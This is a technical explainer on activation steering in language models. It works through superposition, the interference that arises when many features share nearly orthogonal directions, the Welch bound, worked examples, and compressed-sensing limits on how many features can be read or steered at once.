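# Interference limits on activation steering: how many behaviours can be controlled at once when features share nearly orthogonal directions

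## Features, directions and steering vectors

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by adding a vector to its activations while it runs, without changing its weights or the prompt. Someone who wants answers in French, or more cautious answers, finds a vector associated with French or with caution, adds a multiple of it at one layer, and lets the remaining layers work from the altered activations. This adds almost no computation, and the user can remove the vector for the next request. However, language models appear to represent many more properties than they have dimensions, which forces the directions for those properties to overlap, so a push along one direction also shifts the readings along others. With a single gentle push, this disturbance may be too small to notice, but it may not stay small when someone wants to control ten or fifty behaviours at once.

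### The activation vector and the additive model

Nearly all current language models are transformers, stacks of layers that work on one list of numbers for each token (word or piece of a word) in the text. That list is the activation vector h. Its length d, the width, is usually a few thousand. Each layer computes an update and adds it to h, and the running total is called the residual stream. Each layer contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a bank of simple units called neurons. Each neuron adds its own activation times one fixed vector to the stream. A steering vector is also added to the stream, so Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, treat a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector".

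The usual account of what h contains is also additive. A feature is a property of the input or of the intended output that the model represents, such as "written in French" or "mentions a dog". Feature i has a value zᵢ, which is zero when the feature is absent, and a unit vector aᵢ, its feature direction. The activation is the sum

h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ = Az,

where the m feature directions are the columns of the matrix A. Any one text has only a few of the possible properties, so out of m values only some small number k are nonzero.

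According to the linear representation hypothesis, models represent features as directions. The best-known example comes from word embeddings, the vectors that represent single words, where "king" minus "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman". In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) are cautious about how far this generalises. One set of embeddings solved 75% of such analogies on early tests but under 30% on a larger benchmark. The evidence also depends on choosing the right feature. In a network trained on records of the board game Othello, linear classifiers distinguished black stones from white with only 62–75% accuracy, but "my stone" from "your stone" with 99% accuracy. The claim that all features are directions has counterexamples, such as models that represent the days of the week on a circle, while the claim that some features are directions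 is hard to refute. Most work on steering simply assumes the hypothesis.

### More features than dimensions

Two perpendicular directions in a plane can each represent one feature, and the reading of h along one direction doesn't depend on the other feature. A third direction can't be perpendicular to both. The best compromise is to space the three directions 120° apart, so that each pair of unit vectors has an inner product of −½. If only the first feature is active, with a positive value t, the readings along the three directions are t, −t/2 and −t/2. A rectified linear unit (ReLU), which sets negative numbers to zero, removes both false readings and recovers the features exactly. But if all three features are equally active, the vectors cancel and h is zero, just as it would be if none were active. The arrangement works as long as the features seldom occur together.

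Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks can learn to store more features than they have dimensions. They trained a network to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them through a ReLU. When the features were active most of the time, the network stored the two most important in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

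*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works out when sharing one dimension between two features reduces error. Each feature is active with probability p, and the two point in opposite directions. A ReLU reader then errs only when both are active, so the total expected error is 2p². Giving the whole dimension to one feature and ignoring the other produces an expected error of p. Sharing therefore has the lower error whenever p is below one half, and for features active one time in a hundred, its error is fifty times smaller.

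Elhage and colleagues used the term superposition for when a model stores more features than it has dimensions, and interference for the false readings this causes. They conjectured that real language models use superposition on a huge scale, but wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

The conjecture is plausible because random directions in high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) gives the standard argument. Each of m vectors has d entries, each set to +1/√d or −1/√d by a coin flip. The inner product of any two vectors is an average of d random signs, and the chance that its size exceeds some μ is at most 2e^(−dμ²/2). There are fewer than m²/2 pairs, so the chance that any pair exceeds μ is below m²e^(−dμ²/2). At d = 4,096, a common width for models with seven or eight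 billion parameters, a set of 20,000 random directions has roughly an even chance, or better, of containing no pair that overlaps by more than 0.1. If overlaps of up to 0.2 are acceptable, the same calculation allows 10¹⁷ directions. The largest overlap in a set is called its coherence, and there are known lower bounds on coherence for a given d and m.

Lee and colleagues note that two random vectors in a high-dimensional space would be almost perpendicular, so finding the same for two concept vectors in a real model is weak evidence that the arrangement is by design.

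Researchers disagree about how much superposition real models contain. The idea first became popular as an explanation for polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that researchers misread the classic examples, which ordinary architectural faults produced. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. But polysemantic neurons are a poor test of whether feature directions overlap. Shi and colleagues point out that if you rotate two perpendicular feature directions by 45°, each neuron responds to both features while the directions stay exactly perpendicular. Steering also usually acts on the residual stream, which has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons writing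 to it. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, rejects superposition in the neurons but still expects something like it in the stream. Nobody has counted the features there, so m is unknown in everything that follows.

### Storing a feature and reading it back

Elhage and colleagues took it that a feature stored as a direction is one that the next layer can pick out in a single step. Garg and colleagues separate the two ideas. Linear representation means that h is a sum of feature directions. Linear accessibility means that for each feature there is a probe direction bᵢ whose inner product with the activation, ⟨bᵢ, h⟩, gives back the value zᵢ to within some error ε. Substituting the sum for h shows where the error comes from:

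⟨bᵢ, h⟩ = zᵢ⟨bᵢ, aᵢ⟩ + Σ zⱼ⟨bᵢ, aⱼ⟩, summed over all j other than i.

The last term, the interference, depends on the overlap between feature i's probe and the other features' directions. The overlap between the feature directions themselves does not appear in it.

Their illustration has two features, "cat" and "happy". For example, suppose the cat direction is (1, 0) and the happy direction is (0.6, 0.8), which gives them a large overlap, with a dot product of 0.6. The probe for cat can be (1, −0.75) and the probe for happy (0, 1.25). Each probe gives 1 on its own feature and 0 on the other, so the two probes recover both values exactly from any mixture of the features.

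Reading all m features perfectly would require the m-by-m matrix of inner products ⟨bᵢ, aⱼ⟩ to be the identity. That matrix has rank at most d, so when m exceeds d, some interference is unavoidable for any choice of probes. The interference can be severe. If two features point in opposite directions along one line, no linear reader explains more than half the variance of either, however rare they are, although the ReLU reader becomes almost perfect as they become rarer. Reading every feature by inner products also takes more width than reading them by nonlinear methods, and compressed-sensing theory gives the exact gap.

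Garg and colleagues construct sets in which all the feature directions nearly coincide, as do all the probes, yet every feature is still readable. This requires long vectors. If all the vectors have length close to 1, each probe must lie close to its own feature direction, and different features must be nearly perpendicular. Real models could fall anywhere between these cases, so the angle between two feature directions isn't a reliable measure of how much the features interfere with each other.

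### Steering

Steering replaces h with

h′ = h + αv,

where v is the steering vector, here of length 1, and α is its strength. It is convenient to scale α so that α = 1 adds as much of a direction as an input with the feature would normally carry. The reading of any feature j then changes by α⟨bⱼ, v⟩. For the target this is the purpose of the exercise, and for every other feature it is interference.

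The best direction for detecting a feature, its probe, can be a poor one for steering it. In the example above, a push along the cat direction does not change the happy reading, despite the overlap of 0.6. But a push of size α along the cat probe, shortened to length 1, raises the cat reading by 1.25α and lowers the happy reading by 0.75α.

One common way to compute v is the difference of means, which averages the activations at the chosen layer over prompts that show the behaviour and subtracts the average over similar prompts that do not. Under the additive model, this gives the sum of all feature directions, each weighted by how much its average value differs between the two groups. If the behaviour is politeness and the polite prompts are also longer and more formal, the vector will contain length and formality too. Adding it will then change both, even in a model where no two directions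 overlap, because the side effect comes from the choice of prompts. With well-controlled contrasts, the method can work very well. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Makelov and colleagues on a small grammatical task in GPT-2 small, where averages for known attributes reconstructed the activations well enough to preserve the model's behaviour and to edit one attribute at a time.

The other main source of steering vectors is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a long learned list. Its encoder turns h into a long list of coefficients, called latents, and its decoder multiplies each nonzero latent by a direction and adds up the results. Training needs no labels. It penalises both errors in reconstructing h and the use of many latents. Each decoder direction is then a candidate feature direction, and the matching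 row of the encoder is a candidate probe. The two often differ, which has led to confusion over which is the "true" feature. Garg and colleagues argue that a feature has both a direction and a probe. In the best-known demonstration, researchers at Anthropic trained an SAE with 34 million directions on Claude 3 Sonnet, about 12 million of which were in use, and found one for the Golden Gate Bridge. Increasing its coefficient made the model bring the bridge into its answers.

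It is still unclear whether such directions belong to the model or to the autoencoder, and the evidence Shi and colleagues gather is reason for caution. The training objective can reward splitting features that are not split in the data. On artificial data with exactly two underlying features, a randomly constructed list of 1,000 directions scored better than the best list of two. Latents can also miss cases they appear to cover. One that fires on words beginning with S did not fire on "short", because a latent for that particular word fired instead. Autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values score close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations, although random directions do markedly worse on tests of precise behavioural control. More reassuringly, when one group trained two autoencoders from different random starts, 94% of the first one's directions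 had a fairly close match in the second. An SAE direction is best treated as a hypothesis to be tested by intervention.

Neither difference-of-means vectors nor SAE directions are clearly better for steering. Shi and colleagues review a benchmark of 500 concepts that scores outputs from 0 to 2 on fluency, instruction following and presence of the concept. Difference-of-means vectors averaged 0.24 and SAE directions 0.17, while asking for the concept in the prompt averaged 0.89. Choosing the SAE latents more carefully later raised their score considerably. The benchmark did not test whether steering towards the target concept also changed unrelated ones.

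*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) raises a more basic objection, challenging the assumptions that features add and that a larger multiple of a direction means more of the same feature. Under these assumptions, doubling a steering vector should strengthen its effect, and summing two should produce both effects. Hewitt trained a single vector that steers for four different tasks at four different strengths, and a pair of vectors that each steer well for one task but, when summed, steer for a third, unrelated one. Hewitt looked for these vectors on purpose, so they do not show that an ordinary difference-of-means vector behaves this way, but they do show that the layers after the intervention can respond in ways that the vectors' inner products would not predict.

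The symbols used from here on are these:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| h, d | activation vector and its width |
| m, k | number of stored features; number active on one input |
| aᵢ, bᵢ, zᵢ | feature direction, probe direction and value of feature i |
| μ | coherence, the largest absolute inner product between two different feature directions |
| v, α | steering vector and its strength, in units of a normal feature value |
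| s | number of behaviours steered together |
| ε | tolerated error in a reading |

Interference is a change in a reading, and a side effect is a measured change in a behaviour that the steering was not meant to change. Theory predicts interference, but experiments mostly record side effects, and the network's remaining layers lie between the two. For a single push, the open question is how large α⟨bⱼ, v⟩ becomes across the thousands or millions of untargeted features. For several pushes at once, it is how large s can grow before their combined disturbance, added to the interference from the k features already active, exceeds ε.

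## How far one added direction moves the readings of other features

Adding αv to an activation h shifts the reading of feature j by α⟨bⱼ, v⟩. This leakage does not depend on h, so at the layer where the vector is added, it is the same for every text, and doubling α doubles it. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) uses nearly the same quantity, the change in the activation's alignment with each non-target direction, as the damage that a good edit should minimise.

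The size of a shift in a probe's reading depends on the probe's scale. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, illustrate this with three feature directions 120° apart in a plane. If the probes are these directions shrunk to a tenth or a twentieth of their length, no false reading exceeds 0.05, compared with ½ at full length. But each probe's true reading shrinks by the same factor, so its false readings are still half as large as its true one. Every probe below therefore has unit gain, meaning that ⟨bⱼ, aⱼ⟩ = 1, so a shift of 0.1 is a tenth of a normal feature value.

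### The least overlap that any arrangement allows

Suppose that v is itself a feature direction aᵢ, and that each feature's probe is its own direction. Steering then moves feature j by α⟨aⱼ, aᵢ⟩. The largest such shift, over every choice of steered and disturbed feature, is αμ, where μ is the coherence. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, give the classical lower limit on it, the Welch bound:

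μ ≥ √((m − d) / (d(m − 1))).

The bound follows from the m-by-m table of inner products ⟨aᵢ, aⱼ⟩. Each direction has inner product 1 with itself, so the diagonal sums to m, and so do the table's eigenvalues. The vectors have only d coordinates, so at most d eigenvalues are nonzero. A fixed total spread over d numbers has the smallest sum of squares when the numbers are equal, here m/d each, so the squared eigenvalues sum to at least m²/d. That sum equals the sum of the squares of all the entries in the table. Subtracting the m ones on the diagonal leaves at least m²/d − m, or m(m − d)/d, for the m(m − 1) squared overlaps between different features. Their average is therefore at least (m − d)/(d(m − 1)), and the largest can't be smaller than the average.

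The Welch bound depends only on the number of features, m, and the number of dimensions, d, so it holds for any training method. An arrangement meets the bound exactly only if its directions spread evenly over the space and all their overlaps have the same size. The three directions at 120° meet both conditions, and the formula gives ½ for them. The pentagon of five directions in a plane meets only the first. Its squared overlaps sum to 7.5, the minimum possible, but some of the overlaps are 0.31 and others 0.81, so the largest exceeds the bound of 0.61. When m is much larger than d, the bound is very close to 1/√d.

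Borobia and colleagues prove that the same floor on mean squared interference holds for any probes with unit gain, even if they differ from the feature directions, because the matrix of inner products between probes and feature directions still has rank at most d and a diagonal that sums to m. A well-chosen probe can remove the interference between "cat" and "happy", but the mean across all pairs of features cannot fall below the floor.

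The proof also gives the total disturbance from one steering vector. Any of the m features could be the target, so dividing m(m − d)/d by m gives the average: steering one feature at strength α produces squared shifts in all the others that sum to at least

α²(m/d − 1).

Steering a particular feature can disturb the others more or less than this average. Shi and colleagues review a statistic called feature capacity, which for unit vectors is Cᵢ = 1/Σⱼ⟨aᵢ, aⱼ⟩², where the sum includes j = i. Capacity measures the fraction of a dimension devoted to a feature, and the capacities of all features add up to at most d. When each probe is its feature's own direction, steering feature i shifts the other readings by amounts whose squares total α²(1/Cᵢ − 1). A feature in the pentagon has a capacity of 2/5, so this total is 1.5α². A feature with a whole dimension devoted to it has a capacity of 1, so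 steering it doesn't shift the other readings, but the other features have one fewer dimension to share.

### Directions scattered at random

Nobody knows how the feature directions of a large model are arranged, so random directions are the usual reference case. Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013) proved in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* that as the width d grows, the inner products between random unit vectors approach a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1/√d, however many vectors there are.

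That typical overlap is almost the same as the Welch bound for large m, so on average a random arrangement is about as good as the best possible one. Borobia and colleagues tested seven combinations of width and feature count, reading random directions with the best linear probes, and found a mean squared interference between 1.0000 and 1.0005 times the minimum possible. Near-minimum interference in a trained model is therefore not evidence that training arranged its features better than chance would.

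Real dictionaries have slightly more interference than random ones. Borobia and colleagues analysed 40 released matrices, 24 of them SAE decoders and the rest MLP output matrices. Even with the best possible linear probes, all 40 were between 0.6% and 20% above the floor. These are squared quantities, so the typical shift rises by at most about 10%. The excess seems to come from what the model has learned, because SAEs trained by the same recipe on a randomly initialised copy of one model came within 0.7% of the floor at all ten layers tested. However, that comparison covers only one small model. Random dictionaries are a fair guide to the average shift in real ones but a poor guide to the largest, because real feature directions cluster.

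For random directions, the largest shift from a single steering vector follows from the earlier bound on the overlap of two random vectors. Summed over all m features, it allows at most 2me^(−dt²/2) of them, on average, to overlap v by more than t. This number falls to one at

t = √(2 ln(2m) / d),

which is about the largest overlap to expect. The coherence of the whole set is higher, because it is the worst case over all pairs of features and not only the pairs that include the steered one. Cai and colleagues' results put it slightly below √(4 ln m / d). For someone adding one vector, the smaller figure is the relevant one.

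### A worked example

The figures below are calculated from these formulas and the normal distribution, not measured in a model. They assume a width of d = 4,096 and m = 1,000,000 features. Each feature has a random unit direction that also serves as its probe, and the steering vector is one of these directions.

| | α = 1 | α = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Typical shift in another feature's reading | 0.016 | 0.078 |
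| Largest shift | about 0.08 | about 0.42 |
| Features shifted by more than 0.05 | about 1,400 | about 520,000 |
| Features shifted by more than 0.25 | none | about 1,400 |
| Sum of squared shifts | about 243 | about 6,080 |

At α = 1, no other feature is likely to move by even a tenth of its normal value, but the squares of the million small shifts sum to 243, compared with 1 for the intended change in the target. At α = 5, every shift is five times larger and the sum of squares is 25 times larger. The number of features that shift by more than a fixed cut-off can grow much faster than either, because the cut-off is now fewer standard deviations from the mean, where the normal distribution is denser.

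The number of features, m, is unknown. With 100 million features, the typical shift would still be 0.016 and the largest would rise only to about 0.10, but the sum of squares would be about 24,400. We can therefore estimate the disturbance to a single feature fairly reliably without knowing m, but estimating the total disturbance requires an accurate guess at m.

Choosing a different v can't reduce the total disturbance by much either; it only moves the disturbance from some features to others. When the m feature directions are spread evenly over the space, their squared overlaps with any unit vector sum to exactly m/d, about 244 here. For random directions, the sum is close to that.

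The floor does not determine how the total is divided among the other features. Borobia and colleagues describe an extreme arrangement that repeats the same d perpendicular directions. It meets the floor exactly, although every feature has duplicates that no reader could tell apart from it. With this arrangement and about a million features, steering one feature at α = 1 would move about 243 others by their full normal value and leave the rest unchanged. The sum of squares would be the same as in the random case, but the side effects would probably be very different.

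### When later layers add small shifts together

Whether a million tiny shifts matter depends on what the later layers do with them. A neuron might add up 4,096 feature readings, each with a weight of +1 or −1. If the signs of the weights are unrelated to the shifts, the shifts partly cancel, and the neuron's input typically moves by √4,096 × 0.016, or about 1. One feature at normal strength would move the input by the same amount, yet no single reading moved noticeably. If every weight had the same sign as its shift, the input would move by about 50.

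Such an alignment is very unlikely to arise by chance, but an optimiser can search for one. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, trained small classifiers with too few dimensions to keep their classes perpendicular. They calculated, from the overlaps alone, which small change to an input would best push it into the wrong class. The successful attacks they then found by following gradients had cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97 with the calculated changes, compared with about zero for random perturbations. Each attack slightly altered many components of the input, with the signs chosen so that their effects added up. Stevinson and colleagues argue that sparsity keeps interference manageable on natural inputs, but that an attacker can activate combinations of features that natural data never produces.

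A steering vector also comes from outside the model's normal operation, but nobody has chosen it to line up with the weak points of later layers. Its interference should therefore usually be closer to the partly cancelling case than to the worst case.

### When a threshold removes them

A later layer can also remove small readings. A ReLU with a negative bias −θ turns a reading r into max(0, r − θ), so anything below θ becomes zero. Ivanitskiy and colleagues study this method for features that are either absent (0) or present (1). They set θ close to ½ and double the output. If the interference on every feature stays below ½ in size, the outputs show exactly which features are present.

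The threshold removes small interference from absent features but doubles it in present ones. With interference of 0.1, an absent feature produces an output of zero. A feature present at 1 has a reading of 1.1 and produces an output of 2 × (1.1 − 0.5) = 1.2, so the error grows from 0.1 to 0.2. A feature present at only 0.4 is lost, because its output is also zero. Shi and colleagues describe the same trade-off, in which a bias that removes small interference also shrinks real signals.

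In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) argue that interference is easier to handle when only one of two overlapping features is present. The model then only has to separate a high reading from a low one, which common nonlinearities do easily. When both are present, it has to distinguish their combined reading from a stronger reading of one feature, which is much harder. The researchers expect interference to harm features with graded values more, since a weak true signal can look like strong interference. A threshold should therefore protect clear-cut features, such as whether the last two words were "social security", better than matters of degree such as politeness.

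In the worked example, the threshold fails when α times the largest overlap reaches ½. The largest overlap is about 0.08, so this happens at α of roughly 6. Failures then increase quickly, and at α = 10 about 690 absent features have readings above ½. This calculation assumes that nothing else disturbs the readings.

### Interference that was there before the steering

In any real activation, the features already active are interfering with each other. After steering, the full reading of feature j is

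zⱼ + Σ zᵢ⟨bⱼ, aᵢ⟩ + α⟨bⱼ, v⟩,

where the sum runs over the other active features. The sum is the background interference, which would be there without any steering. Comparing the readings just before and just after the vector goes in cancels the background and leaves only α⟨bⱼ, v⟩. A threshold, however, acts on the whole reading, so a shift that would be harmless alone can push a feature over the limit.

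If feature directions are random and k features are active at normal strength, each one shifts the reading of an absent feature by a random amount with standard deviation 1/√d, and together they produce interference of typical size √(k/d). Adding a steering vector of strength α raises this to √((k + α²)/d). Steering therefore disturbs the readings of absent features about as much as α² more active features would, which means one more feature at α = 1 and 100 more at α = 10.

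The next table applies this to the same million features, with a threshold of ½. The figure of 50 active features is illustrative, but some of the SAEs that Borobia and colleagues analysed use 64 latents at a time.

| Steering strength | Absent features above ½, no background | Absent features above ½, 50 features active |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0 | 0 | about 3 |
| α = 1 | 0 | about 4 |
| α = 5 | 0 | about 110 |
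| α = 10 | about 690 | about 4,500 |

A push of α = 5 would produce no false detections on its own, but it produces over a hundred when 50 features are already active. The safe strength therefore depends on how many features the text has already activated, so a vector that is harmless on a simple prompt could be disruptive on a complicated one.

A constant steering vector shifts each feature's reading in the same direction at every token, whereas background interference changes as different features become active and so partly averages out over a passage. Training can also adapt a model to its usual background interference. The bias in Ivanitskiy and colleagues' main theorem includes a term that subtracts the average interference expected from other features. A model trained without steering has no such correction for the steering vector.

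### Whether real models filter small disturbances

Stevinson and colleagues call it an open question whether networks use nonlinear operations to reduce interference, but there is some indirect evidence that they do. Gurnee and colleagues examined seven Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In roughly the first quarter of the layers, neurons tended to combine large input weights with large negative biases, as a neuron that ignores inputs below a threshold would. The pattern was much weaker in later layers, so a steering vector added halfway through a model may be filtered less in this way.

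They also found that adding readings together can help identify a feature. Three neurons in one early layer each responded to "social security" and to many unrelated phrases. The neurons' combined activation separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else, because the unrelated phrases differed from neuron to neuron.

Whole models also resist small disturbances. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) gradually changed the activation just after the first layer from one prompt's value to another's. The output hardly changed over long stretches, then changed sharply at a boundary. Untrained models had no such stable regions, and the boundaries became sharper with training and with model size. A path between two prompts typically crossed only one boundary, while hundreds or thousands of individual gates inside the model switched sign, so the stability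 can't come simply from each gate being unaffected by small changes.

*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) reports experiments that rotate an early activation slightly towards a chosen direction, keeping its length constant, and measure the effect near the end of the model. The models tolerated small rotations but were more sensitive to some directions than to others. Two shifts of equal size under the leakage formula can therefore have very different effects. Earlier work found that this tolerance is greater when more layers lie between the disturbance and the measurement, so vectors added late in the model should receive less correction.

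*Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) injected a steering vector and followed its effect through the later layers. The projection onto the injected direction decayed exponentially, and the activation as a whole turned back towards its undisturbed direction. Interference may still have remained, because later layers may have converted the injected vector into changes along other directions, as they must for steering to affect the output. The decay also weakens the intended change, and raising α to compensate increases every unwanted shift at the injection layer in the same proportion.

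## What compressed sensing guarantees about reading many features at once

The estimates above describe typical interference when feature directions are random. Compressed sensing, the mathematics of reconstructing sparse signals from few measurements, gives conditions that guarantee every reading stays within ε of the true value while k features are active. Up to logarithmic factors, the largest such k grows like √d or like d, depending on the readout method and on whether it must work for every combination of features or only for most.

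### Recovering a sparse vector

Sparse recovery means finding the feature values z from the activation h = Az, given the matrix A and the assumption that z is k-sparse, meaning at most k of its m values are nonzero. Because m exceeds d, the dimension of h, infinitely many vectors z produce the same h, so the sparsity assumption is needed to identify the right one.

That can work only if no two k-sparse vectors produce the same activation. The difference between two of them has at most 2k nonzero entries, so A must not send any nonzero vector of that kind to zero. The restricted isometry property is a stronger version of this condition. A has the property at level r, with constant δᵣ, if

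(1 − δᵣ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Az‖² ≤ (1 + δᵣ)‖z‖²

for every r-sparse z, where ‖z‖ is the ordinary length of z. A then nearly preserves the length of every sparse vector, and different sparse vectors stay well apart after compression.

Searching directly for the solution with the fewest nonzero entries would mean trying an enormous number of combinations. Basis pursuit instead picks, among all vectors z′ with Az′ = h, the one whose entries have the smallest sum of absolute values, which computers can find efficiently.

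The three directions 120° apart in a plane sum to zero, so adding the same number t to all three feature values leaves h unchanged. If only the first feature is active, with value 1, the vectors that produce the same h are (1 + t, t, t). Basis pursuit correctly picks t = 0, which gives the smallest sum of absolute values. If the first two features are active, each with value 1, the candidates are (1 + t, 1 + t, t), and basis pursuit wrongly picks (0, 0, −1). Both this and the true vector, (1, 1, 0), are 2-sparse and produce the same h, so no method could tell them apart without more information. Ivanitskiy and colleagues point out that ruling out negative values removes the ambiguity in this arrangement, as long as no more than two features are active.

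Candès, Tao, Donoho and others proved the classical theorem for the general case around 2006. As Garg and colleagues state it, some matrices A with d of order k log(m/k) allow basis pursuit to recover every k-sparse z exactly, where "of order" means up to a constant factor that does not depend on k or m. Suitable random matrices have this property with high probability. *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition* (Vompa, 2026) cites a later sufficient condition from Candès, δ₂ₖ < √2 − 1 (about 0.41). Under this condition recovery is also stable, so a little noise in h causes only a little error in the recovered z.

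No method of reading the features could work with much less width, provided that each coordinate of h carries a limited amount of information. *Measurement Complexity of Quantum Compressed Sensing* (2026) gives the counting argument. Identifying which k features are active takes at least k log₂(m/k) bits, which the coordinates must supply between them. For 50 active features out of a million, the exact minimum is about 780 bits, or a fifth of a bit per coordinate at d = 4,096. The argument fails if the coordinates have unlimited precision. Vompa also notes that a plain list of the active features and their values needs only on the order of k numbers. But such a list is not a sum of directions, and a small error in one entry can turn one feature into a different one.

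Training determines a language model's feature directions, so the classical theorem applies only if they happen to satisfy a condition like Candès's. A single pair of directions that overlap by more than 0.41 violates it for every k, because the two partly cancel when their coefficients have opposite signs. Such pairs are plausible because real feature directions cluster. However, the condition is sufficient but not necessary, and basis pursuit may still succeed on most inputs.

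### One fixed probe per feature

Basis pursuit solves a new optimisation problem for every activation. A neuron in the next layer does much less: it takes one inner product, adds a bias and applies an activation function. Garg and colleagues therefore ask how large d must be when each feature has one fixed probe. They require ⟨bᵢ, Az⟩ to be within ε of zᵢ for every feature i and every k-sparse z with values between −1 and 1. For a fixed ε, they prove that

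- a width of order k² log m is enough, and
- a width of at least order (k²/log k) log(m/k) is necessary.

For 50 active features out of a million, k log(m/k) is about 500 and k² log m about 34,500, before any constants.

The first result follows if the unit feature directions have coherence below ε/k and each direction serves as its own probe. Each active feature then changes any other feature's reading by less than ε/k, so k active features together change it by less than ε. Random directions have coherence μ once d is of order (log m)/μ², so setting μ = ε/k gives a width of order k² log m/ε².

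This guarantee is weak at realistic sizes. In the earlier worked example, with a million random directions at d = 4,096, the coherence is at most about 0.116. Four active features can move a reading by at most 0.46, so the argument covers any four features at a tolerance of ε = ½. Covering any 50 features at the same tolerance by this argument would take a width of about 550,000. At ε = 0.1, the argument does not cover even one active feature, because the bound of 0.116 already exceeds the tolerance.

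### Why better probes cannot avoid the k²

The construction requires every pair of feature directions to be nearly perpendicular. The second result shows that choosing probes separately from the directions cannot make the required width far smaller. The proof involves searching for a probe that many features disturb in the same direction.

Suppose that some probe bᵢ has inner products of absolute value greater than ε/k with 2k other feature directions. At least k of these inner products have the same sign. If those k features have the value 1 and all others, including feature i, are absent, the reading of feature i is off by more than ε. So it is enough to show that such a probe must exist whenever d is too small.

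The table of all inner products ⟨bᵢ, aⱼ⟩ has rank at most d, and its diagonal entries are close to 1. Alon proved that if an r-by-r table has ones on the diagonal and all its other entries are smaller than μ, its rank is at least of order log r/(μ² log(1/μ)). Garg and colleagues apply this theorem to every group of r = m/(4k + 1) features, with μ = ε/k, because applying it once to the whole table would guarantee only one large entry. If d is below the resulting bound, every such group contains an interfering pair, in which one feature's probe responds to the other's direction by more than ε/k.

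The interfering pairs can be drawn as a graph, with a dot for each feature and a line between each interfering pair. Any r dots have at least one line among them, so by Turán's theorem the graph has at least m²/(2r) − m/2 lines. Each line accounts for at least one large response by one of the m probes. Some probe must therefore have at least m/(2r) − ½ large responses, which equals 2k for the chosen r.

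The theorem requires ε to be larger than √5·k^(3/2)/√m. With a million features and ε = ½, it applies only when k ≤ 36, so it does not cover 50 active features. Shi and colleagues state a more cautious range, with k at most of order log m and m sufficiently large.

### Biases, activation functions and the geometry of probes

Adding a bias and an activation function to each probe does little to reduce the width required. Garg and colleagues consider features that are either absent or present, and require only that a threshold on each reading separate the two cases for every k-sparse input. The same lower bound on width applies when k is below √m. An increasing activation function preserves the order of the readings, so if a threshold on its output separates present from absent, a threshold on the original reading does too.

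This is consistent with the earlier example of two opposite features on one line. The ReLU made the average error small in that example, but the theorem is about the worst input, which there has both features active. Vompa observes that the same limit applies to the encoder of a standard SAE, because it is also a linear map followed by an activation function. Garg and colleagues leave open the case where the reader has two or more layers.

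The lower bound restricts the overlaps between probes and other features' directions, not those among the feature directions themselves. To build the readable sets mentioned earlier, in which all the feature directions nearly coincide, Garg and colleagues start from nearly perpendicular unit vectors c₁, …, cₘ, a* and b*, and set

aᵢ = cᵢ + λa* and bᵢ = cᵢ + λb*.

All the feature directions share a large component along a*, and all the probes share one along b*. Since a* and b* are nearly perpendicular, these shared parts contribute almost nothing to ⟨bᵢ, aⱼ⟩. With λ = 3, any two feature directions have a cosine similarity of about 0.9, while each has a similarity of only about 0.1 with its own probe.

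This arrangement multiplies the width that the proof requires by (1 + λ)⁴, or 256 for λ = 3. If the feature directions are rescaled to length 1, each probe needs a length of about 10 to keep unit gain. A random disturbance to the activation then moves the readings about ten times as far as it would with probes of length 1.

### A fixed active set and random directions

Vompa drops the requirement that one dictionary work for every combination of features. The feature directions are independent random unit vectors, each serving as its own probe, and the set of k active features is fixed before the directions are drawn. Their values can be anything between −1 and 1 that does not depend on the directions. Let η be the acceptable probability of failure and β the fraction of the tolerance ε reserved for noise in the activation. If

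d ≥ (2k / ((1 − β)²ε²)) ln(2m/η),

then with probability at least 1 − η the interference on all m readings stays within (1 − β)ε. The required width is of order k log m, which is linear in k.

The proof formalises the earlier estimate that k active features produce interference of typical size √(k/d). Each active feature contributes its value times the inner product of two random directions. Vompa shows that these inner products are no more prone to extreme values than a normal variable with variance 1/d. The contributions are independent, so the chance that their sum exceeds t is at most 2e^(−dt²/(2k)). Summing this bound over the m readings gives the lemma.

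The same calculation shows where the k² comes from. To extend the guarantee to every possible active set, we would also have to add up the chance of failure over all sets of k features. There are roughly (m/k)^k or more such sets, so the logarithm in the lemma would gain a term of at least k ln(m/k). The lemma already multiplies that logarithm by k, so the required width would be of order k² log(m/k).

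With d = 4,096, a million features, no noise and a 1% chance of failure, the lemma covers 26 active features at ε = ½. The normal approximation suggests the true limit is about 31, so looseness in the proof explains little of the gap. At ε = 0.1, the lemma covers only one active feature. It is therefore much easier to tell which features are present than to measure their values accurately.

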